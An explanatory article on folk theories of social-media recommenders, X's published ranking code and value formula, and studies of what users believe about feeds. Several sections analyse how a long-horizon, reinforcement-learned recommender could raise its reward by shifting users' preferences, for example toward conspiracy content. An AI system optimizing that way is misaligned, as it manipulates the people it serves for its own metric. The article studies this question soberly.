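# Folk theories of recommender algorithms and whether engagement optimizers pursue goals

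## What a recommender is and which questions are in dispute

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order. Recommenders arrange the posts on Facebook and Instagram, the videos on TikTok and YouTube, the films on Netflix and the products on Amazon. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, according to a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Article 3 of the European Union's Digital Services Act defines the term more broadly, as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or to set its order or prominence, including in search results.

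Most of the argument is about social media feeds. Their recommenders learn to predict and increase engagement, meaning recorded reactions to an item such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Researchers in human-computer interaction study what users believe about these recommenders. Computer scientists ask whether recommenders could increase engagement by changing what users want, and philosophers ask whether recommenders can have goals.

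### Three claims in one complaint

When a person puts her phone down after half an hour of political quarrels and says, "the algorithm wants me angry", she is expressing a belief about how her feed works, claiming that it makes her angrier than she would be without it, and attributing a want to software. Listeners tend to accept or reject all three claims together, although evidence for one does little to support the others.

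An interviewer can find out what a user believes about a feed without knowing anything about the ranking code, but those beliefs may not match the feed's actual effects. A feed can influence people who have no theory of how it works. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites earlier research in which more than half of 40 participants did not know that Facebook curated their News Feed, and its own results show that users favoured posts placed higher even when they may not have thought of rank as an influence. Users can also believe in an effect that never happened. Reach varies a great deal on its own, and Narayanan notes that users whose reach is low sometimes wrongly conclude that a platform has "shadowbanned" them, meaning that it has quietly shown their posts to fewer people.

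The feed's effect on her is harder to establish, because her anger has several possible sources. She may have been angry already when she opened the feed. She may follow angry people, who may have learned that furious posts get more replies. Narayanan objects to choosing between "people on Twitter are too negative" and "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity", and holds that such patterns emerge from users and ranking together. If he is right, nobody can tell how much the recommender contributed by looking at the feed alone. They would also need to know how similar people would feel under a different ranking.

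Another dispute is whether recommenders want anything. Smith (2021) rejects the idea in *You Are Not An Algorithm*, arguing that social media platforms are not beings at all, let alone intelligent ones. A milder response is that people who say an algorithm wants something are speaking loosely about the engineers and executives behind it. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a post on a philosophy blog, finds this reasonable but limited, because machine-learning systems often behave in ways that their makers never intended. Narayanan's example of such behavior is the advertisements for earwax and toenail-fungus remedies that follow people around the web. Viewers easily suspect a devious mind behind them. He explains that almost nobody clicks on advertisements, so a revolting picture that draws a click from one viewer in a thousand counts as a success, and the system records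 nothing about everyone who recoiled.

The earwax case is a problem for both of the easy answers. Nobody had to decide to disgust the public, so it is awkward to treat the complaint as one about executives. But the software reliably pushed toward more clicks, and disgusting pictures were one way to get them, so the outcome was not an accident either. Whether that kind of push counts as wanting depends on which test of agency one adopts.

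### Engagement and the two kinds of feed

A company that runs a feed may care about advertising revenue, whether people come back next year, and perhaps civic life. Its software can't use these goals directly to choose which post to show a particular person at a given moment, but it can use clicks and likes, which arrive immediately and for every post. Narayanan therefore defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, and describes it as a proxy for the company's larger goals. To predict it, he writes, most major platforms try to answer one question: "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?"

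An algorithmic feed orders posts by predicted engagement. Platforms usually predict several reactions separately and combine them in a weighted sum, called the value formula. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. This is also an algorithm, though a very simple one, so the names are slightly misleading. Narayanan denies that it is neutral, because accounts with a large reach still tend to gain more of it. Users of a chronological feed also miss posts that arrive while they are asleep or at work. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, users were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms in the European Union must now offer a way of recommending content that is not based on profiling the user. A chronological feed is one obvious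 way to comply.

Over two decades, platforms have changed how a post travels, from subscription to network to algorithm. Under subscription, a post reaches the people who signed up for its author; in the 2000s neither Facebook nor Twitter let users reshare what they saw. Resharing created the network model, in which a post can pass from follower to follower and go viral. Twitter worked almost purely this way until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. In the algorithmic model, the software picks the posts that each user will most probably react to, whoever wrote them, and a large following no longer guarantees an audience. Platforms mix all three models but have shifted sharply towards the algorithmic one. Americans now spend 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's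 *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the government's antitrust case against Meta, which owns both. Short videos by strangers, selected by a recommender, have taken most of the space. On TikTok, people spend more than 70 percent of their time in the algorithmic For You feed. The Facebook and Instagram figures come from Meta's own exhibits, and Meta had an interest in showing that its apps are no longer mainly about friends, but the court accepted the figures after a six-week trial.

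When the woman with the phone saw only her friends' posts in her feed, she had chosen most of its contents herself, and the ranking could do little more than reorder them. Now the feed draws on millions of items by people she has never heard of.

### Beliefs, preferences and training

Her complaint is an example of a folk theory, an informal belief that a user forms to explain what a technical system does and why. Another example is "If I stop liking my cousin's posts, Facebook will stop showing them to me." Researchers have not settled on one definition. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) collects four definitions used in the field. All four describe folk theories as informal knowledge, but only some require them to give causes. The looser definitions have an advantage here because they include both vague notions of the algorithm as a mysterious presence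 and detailed accounts of what it counts.

Folk theories are broader than what designers call mental models. A mental model is a person's idea of how a system responds to her actions. It can be good without describing the mechanism, just as people can set a refrigerator's dial without knowing thermodynamics. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that folk theories also include beliefs about the builders' motives, such as the belief that the platform's goals conflict with the user's. They add that researchers who collect folk theories are mostly interested in how users perceive a system and seldom ask whether the theories are correct. The large literature on what people think about feeds therefore leaves open how often they are right.

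A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, not in what the user sees or knows. Suppose a man's feed fills with chess clips. So far, only what he sees has changed. If he learns from a clip that a tournament is on and watches it, what he knows has also changed, but he may already have been interested in chess. His preferences have shifted if, months later, he picks chess over the football he used to prefer, from a list that no recommender arranged.

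Whether a recommender could benefit from such a shift depends largely on how engineers train it. They can take a log of which users liked which posts, adjust a model until its predictions match the log, and then rank new posts by those predictions. This procedure doesn't reward the model for what happens to the user afterwards. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system learns by trial and feedback to maximize a reward summed over a sequence of actions. It recommends something, records the response, and adjusts its later choices to raise the total. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, gives the example of a neural network that picks videos on a platform like YouTube, with watch time as the reward and a discount on minutes further in the future.

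A related question is how far into the future the system counts a viewer's reactions. A myopic recommender counts only the immediate reaction to the item it is choosing, while a long-horizon recommender also counts later reactions. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A comedy clip would hold a viewer for five minutes today, and she would watch for another five minutes on each of the next two days. The first episode of a conspiracy series would hold her for only three minutes today, but it would interest her in the subject, and she would watch for eight minutes on each of the next two days.

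| | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Conspiracy series | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 |

The myopic recommender compares five minutes with three and shows the comedy, while the long-horizon one compares fifteen with nineteen and shows the series. With discounting, where each day counts for a fixed fraction of the day before, the series still wins whenever that fraction is above about 0.46. The extra minutes come entirely from the viewer's new taste, so the long-horizon recommender scores higher by changing her taste, without any ill will. A myopic recommender might change it too, but only by accident, since its score excludes the later minutes.

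A longer horizon is sometimes safer. According to Narayanan, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a system that counted only the first weeks would have kept bothering people with the extra notifications. Systems trained by the same method can also have different horizons. A company can train an ordinary predictor on whether users return next month, and that predictor will favour items that bring people back.

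### Why the questions belong together

*Bonsai* (2025) describes users' folk theories as consequential because they drive what users do, which influences what the algorithm delivers. Someone who thinks that lingering on a video counts as a vote for it will scroll faster past videos she doesn't want more of, and her scrolling then enters the data. Beliefs can also set off open resistance, as when Twitter users rallied under #RIPTwitter against proposed changes to their timeline. How a system is trained also affects how reasonable it is to say that it wants something. Saying that a system wants its users angry is a stretch if it only sorts posts by their similarity to earlier successes, but less of one if it plans over weeks and scores better when users are angry.

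People usually recognize goals through cues such as a body, self-propelled movement and persistence over time. Crook observes that a feed lacks nearly all of these, although the software behind it can be very effective at reaching its target. Feeds are therefore a good test of whether people notice optimization when these cues are missing.

The first question to ask about a particular feed is what its ranking maximizes, because most of the later questions depend on the answer. Answering it means identifying the reactions the system predicts and the weight it gives each one, based on code, company documents or an outside test of the platform. What users believe is a separate question, for which their own accounts are the evidence. Those beliefs can then be checked against the ranking. Popowski and colleagues did this with 1,250 participants and 25 ranking algorithms. Each participant saw a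 feed ordered by one of the algorithms, then guessed which of two new posts that algorithm would rank higher. A theory that does no better than chance in such a test has failed as a prediction.

The next question is whether a recommender can increase its reward by changing people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has argued that a system built to maximize clicks can, because it can make its users more predictable. That is a claim about the training set-up, and one can largely assess it on paper by asking whether the reward would rise if the user's preferences changed. Even if it would, a learning system might not discover this, so the natural next step is to run one on simulated users and observe what it does.

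Evidence about real people has to meet a higher standard. A person who spends more hours on angry videos may have come to want them, or the feed may be exploiting an impulse she would disown if asked the next morning. To tell which, researchers need a measure of what she wants other than her clicks. To show that the platform caused the change, they need an experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds and follows them long enough to see whether their preferences change.

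It is worth arguing over the word "agent" only after those results are in, and the argument needs a stated test that at least some software fails. Whether people notice the goal is a question for psychology. Crook suspects that failing to notice it does harm, because people are less guarded with something they take for a mere tool, but he calls this the most contentious step in his argument. An experiment would support this step if users who came to see the feed as pursuing a goal then used it more carefully than users who did not.

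## Establishing what the ranking system optimizes

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X's engineers released a first version in January 2026, updated it in May and added much more in August. Its For You feed is therefore the best case for seeing how software assembles a feed, and how many separate decisions the phrase "it maximizes engagement" covers.

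### From a request to a feed

When a user opens the app, X's software fetches her recent likes, replies and other reactions, along with the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidates, the posts that might go into her feed. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates in the documentation for its May version. A component called Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts she follows. Another, Phoenix, searches posts by everyone else. It represents the user and each post as a long list of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. This search can be crude because, as Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, it only has to cut an enormous stock of posts down to a manageable number for a slower, more accurate model to rank.

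Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts she has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted. The removed posts are never scored, even if she would have enjoyed them.

For each remaining post, Phoenix uses her history to estimate the probability of fifteen reactions. This part of Phoenix is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the Grok-1 language model. Eleven reactions count in a post's favour: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, lingering, and following the author. The other four count against it: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. This list comes from the May documentation. The August code has about sixty predictions, according to JOPR's *A Like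 Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the repository with the help of AI.

X designed the transformer so that the prediction for one candidate post cannot depend on the other candidates. This makes scores stable enough to store and reuse, but it also means that the model cannot account at this stage for a user who would enjoy one angry post and be sick of them by the fifth.

After X's software combines the predictions into a score, it adjusts that score by rules that X's staff wrote. According to JOPR's reading of the August code, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third 43.75 percent, and so on down to a floor of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 percent of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around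 fifteenth place. A further step spreads out similar posts. The software then selects 50 posts, checks them again for spam, violence and the like, and shows 35. The advertising system can still move posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones.

### The value formula at work

Written out, the value formula is:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

An example with invented weights and invented probabilities, for a formula with only three reactions, shows what this does.

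| | Like | Reply | Block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (invented) | 1 | 10 | −50 | |
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.34 |

Post A gets 0.10 for likes and 0.10 for replies and loses 0.05 for blocks, for a total of 0.15. Post B gets 0.04 for likes and 0.50 for replies and loses 0.20 for blocks, for a total of 0.34. So B ranks first, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like A as B and four times as likely to block B's author as A's.

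The ranking depends heavily on numbers that people chose. If the company cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 5, A would outrank B by 0.10 to 0.09, with the same predictions and the same user. The later adjustments can matter as much. If B were its author's third post in the feed, X's rule for repeated authors would lower its score to just under 0.149, and A would narrowly outrank it.

X's real weights are on a different scale. JOPR lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. Social Media Today lists the penalties as −234 for a report, which matches JOPR's figure, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. With these weights for likes, replies and blocks, post A would score 0.069 and post B 0.146, so B would still come first.

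As JOPR explains, the formula uses the probability that this particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has received. Readers of the August release were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have any influence. If Phoenix gave post B a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report from her, B would lose 0.234 and drop below A. For a viewer with no inclination to report it, B could stay at the top.

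A weight can also encode a business aim. When Twitter published an earlier version of its code in 2023, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, pointed out a multiplier for subscribers to Twitter Blue, the company's paid service. It could double a subscriber's score among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among those who did. This multiplier can be explained without a theory of what readers enjoy. Platforms change their weights often, so any statement about them needs a date. When the Knight Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, there was already a revised set of weights on GitHub, the site where Twitter had put its code.

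### What X has kept back

X published code showing the structure of its ranking system in January. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the release left out the weights, the trained model, the training data, and any account of how the system ranks advertisements, which Elon Musk had promised to include. X called the code "representative" of its internal model, apart from some changes for scale.

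The May update added a small trained version of Phoenix, about three gigabytes, that outsiders could run, but it still omitted the ranking weights. Roberg (2026) found in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the code referred to more than sixty settings, such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT and REPORT_WEIGHT, in a module that X had left out.

Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X supplied the weights in August, in a release 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying that publication would help people evade them. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X also says that outside researchers trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system on their own before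 the release. That is a useful check that the code works, but it doesn't give anyone the model that serves the live feed. An anonymous guide to the August code, *What's missing* (2026), lists that model's trained parameters and the advertising auction among the things X still withholds.

An outsider now knows that X counts a probable reply ten times as heavily as a probable like, but she can't calculate those probabilities for a real user. The reply weight promotes insults over jokes, for example, only if Phoenix gives insults a higher chance of a reply. Whether it does can't be determined from the published formula, only by observing real feeds.

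### Where an objective can sit

X's pipeline has at least three places where someone decides what counts as success, and some recommenders have a fourth. "It maximizes engagement" means something different at each one.

Engineers train the predictor to be accurate by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions were. For a yes-or-no reaction such as a reply, a common choice is the logarithmic loss. If the model predicted a reply with probability p, the loss is −ln p when the user replies and −ln(1 − p) when she doesn't. Suppose she replies to 5 in 100 posts of a certain kind. A model that predicts 0.05 every time has an average loss of about 0.20, while one that predicts 0.20 has an average loss of about 0.29, so overestimating how often she replies increases the loss. The claim is therefore false at this level, because the training rewards correct forecasts of engagement,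 including the forecast that she will ignore a post.

The choice of what to predict still matters. Netflix originally predicted how many stars a viewer would give a film, and in 2006 it offered a million dollars for a better method. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. It now ranks them by expected watch time. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches, even though they also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and survey answers, because records of watching were orders of magnitude more plentiful.

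The value formula makes engagement a target. The software sorts posts by their weighted score, so it picks the posts with the highest predicted engagement, as weighted by the company, for this viewer at this moment. The formula has no term for what happens later. Its weights can be harmful even if the loss function used to train the predictor is harmless.

The company also chooses between versions of the whole system, usually by A/B test. It gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else, for example by how many open the app on a given day. That measure need not appear anywhere in the ranking code. Narayanan describes a case from Facebook in early 2021. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model on their answers so that it could demote the bad ones. The first version suppressed objectionable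 posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version instead.

Here "it maximizes engagement" describes what the staff do over many rounds of testing. If they reject every version that makes people open the app less, the surviving versions will tend to be good at bringing people back, whatever the formula is. This selection is slow and misses some effects. A company can rarely run an A/B test for six months, and if a user quits after half a year of mild disappointment, many other changes made in that time might explain why. An A/B test also can't detect harm to society at large, because the harm would reach people in both groups.

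Finally, engineers can use reinforcement learning to train the recommender itself on a long-term reward. This is the only one of these places where the learning system is trained toward a long-term target, which is why it matters so much to the argument about changing users.

### Reinforcement learning in live recommenders

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen et al., 2019) describes a system of this kind that Google used on YouTube. The recommender is a policy, a rule that assigns each of millions of videos a probability of being recommended, given what the user has watched. Training raises the probability of videos that were followed by high rewards and lowers it for the others. The training data came from older recommenders, which had shown some videos far more often than the new policy would. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each recorded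 recommendation by the new policy's probability of making it, divided by the old system's. If the old system had shown a video with probability 0.10 and the new one would show it with probability 0.02, that record gets a weight of one fifth.

The reward was summed over a window of 4 to 10 hours, which extends beyond a single click but is far shorter than the months over which a person's politics might change.

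Facebook used the method to decide whether to send a user a particular notification or drop it. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the live system. Its reward increased with the user's later activity on Facebook and decreased with each notification it sent, so it had to learn whether a notification would lead to activity that wouldn't have happened without it. The system had a long-run objective, but it did not rank the feed.

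Some platforms use bandits, a simpler relative of these methods. A bandit tries out options and shifts towards those that get better responses. According to Narayanan, bandits automate part of running A/B tests. X's August code includes one for trying out posts that few people have seen, though JOPR reports that it is off by default. An ordinary bandit counts the response to each choice and doesn't plan a sequence of choices, so its use isn't evidence that a system optimizes over a long horizon. X's documentation describes predicted reactions and weights for its main ranking, but no long-term reward.

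It is not known how many of today's feeds use a long-term reward. A paper can show that a company tried a method on real users, but not that the company still uses it years later or what share of recommendations it decides. A recommender may also use reinforcement learning to gather candidates and ordinary prediction to rank them, so even if YouTube uses reinforcement learning, something else may determine the order of the videos a user sees. Showing that a particular feed's reward favors planning ahead therefore requires evidence about that feed. The 2019 paper is evidence that such a system is practical at YouTube's scale, but it provides little evidence about other platforms.

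### Signals other than engagement

Platforms do collect information about users beyond what they click and watch. The hard part is finding out how much it affects the ranking.

Mutes and reports count heavily against a post in X's formula, but they are still engagement by Narayanan's definition, because they are momentary actions that the software records. They capture strong dislike but are much worse at capturing later regret. A user who enjoys an evening on the platform and decides the next day that it was wasted had no reason to press anything at the time.

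A platform can use surveys to ask her directly. The "good for the world" model is the clearest documented case of a major platform using survey answers in its ranking, and it shows both that the technique works and how a platform may limit it. According to JOPR, X's August code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. This doesn't prove that the answers influence what users see, because a company might use them only to compare versions or to report on satisfaction.

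Facebook also wrote a preference for friends into its formula by hand. From 2018 it ranked posts by a score it called "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted reactions, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. If people liked their friends' posts better than those of brands, Narayanan argues, the predictor should have learned that from the data. He reads the adjustment as a deliberate attempt to resist engagement optimization and accept fewer immediate reactions for the sake of long-term satisfaction, which the algorithm couldn't measure.

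Platforms also rank posts by factors other than engagement. They demote posts that a classifier rates as probable hate speech and vary the authors and topics in a feed, and some adjust for fairness between creators. Narayanan says the code that calculates engagement may be only a small fraction of the whole, but he still considers it the core. That seems right for the feeds whose workings are known. But much of the evidence about Facebook comes from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. Few of them date from after the first half of 2020, so they are a poor guide to how Meta uses surveys in 2026.

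### Slogans and stray posts

"Meaningful social interactions" also shows that an objective's name can mislead. Facebook said the change would show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. In the formula, a reshare counted thirty times as much as a like. By 2019 the company had realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, and because divisive posts reliably get comments, Narayanan suspects that this fix backfired as well. He adds that outsiders can't be sure without more documents, and he attributes such outcomes to both the design and the users. People who relied on the slogan would have expected a calmer feed, but the weights gave at least some cause to worry.

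In its documentation, X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". The features were inputs to the predictor, which now learns from records of behaviour instead of from measurements that engineers devised. The ranking still depends on human judgement. People at X chose the 0.75 for strangers' posts and the steep discount for prolific authors, and they raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between users who follow each other.

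A single bad recommendation is also poor evidence of what the system optimizes. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5 percent. Since nearly every recommendation fails by the system's own measure, a post that repels someone may be just another wrong guess. It may also have been shown for a reason unrelated to the user's tastes. On X, a strange post from an unknown account in fifteenth place could be there because of the rule that gives small accounts a chance. A user who refreshes within three minutes may get posts from the same stored batch and conclude that the software is pushing them on purpose.

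## Finding out how people picture the algorithm

A user who decides that X is pushing certain posts at her on purpose may never tell anyone, so researchers who study folk theories have to elicit them, and what they find depends partly on the method. An interviewer can follow one person's reasoning in detail but can't tell how common it is. A survey can count the people who hold a belief, but researchers must first know which beliefs to ask about. Public complaints are unprompted, but they are seldom long enough to explain what the person means.

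Another, earlier problem is that anyone who asks "How do you think the algorithm chooses your posts?" has already told the participant that an algorithm chooses them.

### Asking about an imaginary friend

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, avoided this problem. They recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and asked each to suppose that a friend called Sarah had posted a public story for all her friends to see. Participants then said whether the story would appear in their own News Feed. They were also asked whether they had missed stories they would have liked to see, and why. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5 percent) assumed that everything their friends posted reached their feed. They thought that if they missed a story, it was because they had scrolled too fast or hadn't looked at Facebook often enough.

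The other fifteen knew that Facebook left things out. Twelve of them had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others. Seven had reasoned that there was simply too much material to show, and only three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. Those who knew opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, against 7 for those who didn't, while length of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. All seven participants who managed a page or group knew. Page managers had a strong hint, because Facebook shows them how many people each post has reached.

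Eslami and her co-authors conclude that looking at a filtered feed is not enough to learn that it is filtered, and that people have to engage with it actively. The first conclusion seems safe, but the second could partly reverse cause and effect, since someone who already knows about the filter has more reason to look for the settings.

The 62.5 percent figure is also hard to generalize. The researchers set quotas so that the group would roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status, but 21 of the 40 participants were students or employees of the University of Illinois. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The sessions took place between April and November 2013, according to the website Social Science Space. They show that many daily users of a large platform could be entirely unaware of its filter, but they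 can't be used to estimate how many people are unaware of it now.

Some participants had explained the filter's effects without suspecting a filter. Seven assumed that certain friends never posted. One thought an acquaintance had closed her account because of family troubles, and another had concluded from a woman's silence that the two of them weren't close. A questionnaire about algorithms would probably have missed these theories, because they were about friends.

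### Showing people what the feed left out

The same team built an application called FeedVis to show participants the difference between their feed and everything their friends had posted. One screen showed all the friends' stories in the left column, with those missing from the feed on a white background, and the stories Facebook had put in the feed over the past week or less in the right column. Another screen grouped friends by whether almost none, about half, or nearly all of their stories had appeared in the feed. Designers call such an interface "seamful" because it exposes some of the seams in an automated system that usually looks smooth.

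Many participants were shocked, and one compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*. Then they read the stories Facebook had hidden, many of which were birthday wishes, likes and comments among their friends that didn't concern them. By the end, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filter. When the researchers let them rearrange the results, they moved 43 percent of their friends to a different category but only 17 percent of the stories. They apparently disagreed with Facebook much more about which friends mattered to them than about which posts they wanted to read.

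While they looked, participants explained aloud what they thought was going on. The team drew ten folk theories from these interviews and published them in 2016 in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* lists all ten with quotations. The theories fall into four groups, according to what the user thinks decides whether a post appears.

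| What decides | Theory | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own actions | Personal Engagement | The more she interacts with a friend, the more she sees of that friend |
| | Control Panel | Things she has hidden or adjusted in the settings stay out of her feed |
| The post | Global Popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| | Format | Text, photos and videos reach audiences of different sizes |
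| | Original Content | A photo of one's own travels further than one reshared from another page |
| The friend | Narcissus | People like her, such as members of the same club, appear more often |
| | Loud and Quiet Friends | Friends who post constantly crowd out the others |
| | Fresh Blood | New friends appear more often |
| Facebook itself | Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything, including her politics, and nobody can fathom it |
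| | Randomness | Facebook picks some of each friend's posts by chance |

The participant whom Quartz quotes for the Format Theory was sure that plain text reaches more people than a photo or video. Karrie Karahalios, one of the researchers, apparently described the theory in a 2017 talk as the belief that photos and films are what spread. The source for her talk is Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017), a set of hurried notes whose writer warns that they are unreliable. If the notes are right, two people who "hold the Format Theory" could give opposite advice about what to post.

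FeedVis also changed people's theories. According to the 2016 paper, users who had seen the seams could develop theories quickly. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), a later paper on algorithmic transparency, adds that the design helped people form and compare several theories. According to the notes on Karahalios's talk, people had four theories before they saw the interface (Personal Engagement, Global Popularity, Narcissus and Format) and developed new ones afterwards, including the idea that Facebook was wisely removing whatever would bore them.

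That helps designers who want users to think about ranking, but it makes it harder to find out what users thought beforehand. Most of these participants did not know a filter existed when they arrived. An hour later they were explaining how it worked to researchers who had asked them to describe any patterns they saw, so some of the ten theories may have been first guesses made on request. As a precaution, the team interviewed people before, during and after they used FeedVis, which at least makes it possible to tell old beliefs from new ones.

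Participants may also trust a researcher's software too much. The 2018 paper describes an earlier experiment with KnowMe, a program that infers personality traits from a person's posts. Users readily deferred to its results, and one said, "that's who the system says I am". The claim presented in FeedVis was more modest, but even its "Shown Stories" column included posts that the user might never have scrolled down to.

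Seamful designs do not always persuade people to accept an algorithm's decisions. Eslami's doctoral thesis, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (2019), published under her full surname, Eslamimehdiabadi, also covers Yelp's review-filtering software. When she gave people more information about how a review filter reached a decision, they understood the decision better but were no more likely to agree with it.

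### Tracing where a theory comes from

For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people for 60 to 90 minutes each about the platform they posted to most, which was Facebook for twelve, Instagram for ten and Twitter for six. The interviewers began by asking participants about their own posts, especially any that had gone badly, and the audience they had expected. Whenever a participant made a claim about how the platform worked, the interviewers asked where the idea came from. If participants asked whether they were right, the interviewers said they didn't know.

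During the conversation, the interviewer listed every factor the participant thought might affect who saw a post. In the second half, the interviewer put each factor on a card and the participant arranged the cards to show how the platform decided. Most people produced a ranked list or a rough flowchart. The interviewer went through the arrangement card by card, asking for reasons, and only afterwards handed over cards with factors from earlier research, such as location or celebrity. Participants were asked to fit in as many of these as they liked.

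The order matters because the first arrangement contains only what the participant had brought up herself. The second may contain things she had never thought of until a researcher handed her a card, and a study that started with the full deck could not separate these from her own ideas.

DeVito and his co-authors found that people drew on information from both inside and outside the platform. A user might notice that a close friend's post never appeared, or hear from somebody else how the feed works. Most theories combined several such sources, and people varied widely in how ready they were to revise them. This complicates the list of ten, because a participant could believe in both Personal Engagement and Global Popularity, rank one above the other, and change the order after a post did poorly. Recording her as a believer in one theory would omit this ranking, which she uses to decide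 what to do when the two conflict.

All 28 participants were between 19 and 25 and belonged to a university community in the American Midwest. The researchers stopped recruiting at "saturation", the point where further interviews no longer bring up new themes. This is a sensible way to find a group's common ideas, but it can miss rare ones. If 5 percent of users held some theory, a random sample of 28 would include none of them about a quarter of the time. A theory common among pensioners might never come up in interviews with students at one university, however many the researchers held.

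### Reading complaints that nobody asked for

Interviews also make people more articulate. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) avoided this by studying what Twitter users wrote to one another. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would replace its newest-first timeline with one ordered by relevance to each user. Over five days, people protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. After removing retweets and anything not in English, the researchers had 102,827 tweets from 71,171 accounts.

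Coders read 10,050 of the tweets and recorded whether each was positive or negative, what type of complaint it made, and what theory of the algorithm it implied. The researchers used these tweets to train software that classified the rest. On a scale where 1 means no errors, the software scored 0.83 for positive or negative feeling, 0.76 for the theory, and 0.67 for the type of complaint. The results for the hand-coded tweets and the full set were similar.

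Most theories were abstract. People saw the algorithm as an outside force about to change Twitter, but didn't explain how. Only some theories were operational, meaning they described what the algorithm would do. In two invented examples, "algorithms kill everything good" is abstract, while "it will bury anyone without a big following" is operational. People with more detailed theories also tended to make more specific complaints. Users objected mainly because they expected Twitter to work in a certain way and thought it was about to stop doing so.

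These tweets don't show that most people's ideas about algorithms are vague. Tweets are short, and nobody asked these users to explain what they meant, as an interviewer would have. A hashtag about the death of Twitter also attracts people who are already annoyed.

The protesters were also reacting to a rumour about upcoming software that none of them had used. Twitter did introduce a ranked feed in 2016, as Narayanan notes, but DeVito and his co-authors call the BuzzFeed report false because Twitter did not make the changes it described. #RIPTwitter is therefore good evidence of what the word "algorithm" suggested to Twitter users in 2016, but not of how people explain a feed they see every day.

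### Metaphors and feelings

Many people who can't explain how a ranking system works can still compare it to something. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) asked 3,375 people for metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter. In a second study, with 1,547 people, they reduced the metaphors to a smaller number of underlying theories using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to go together. They then repeated the analysis with another 1,597 people.

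The samples are far larger than in any of the interview studies, and the repetition makes it less likely that the groupings arose by chance. A metaphor is also easier to give than an explanation, so the method gets answers from people who would have told an interviewer they had no idea how the algorithm works.

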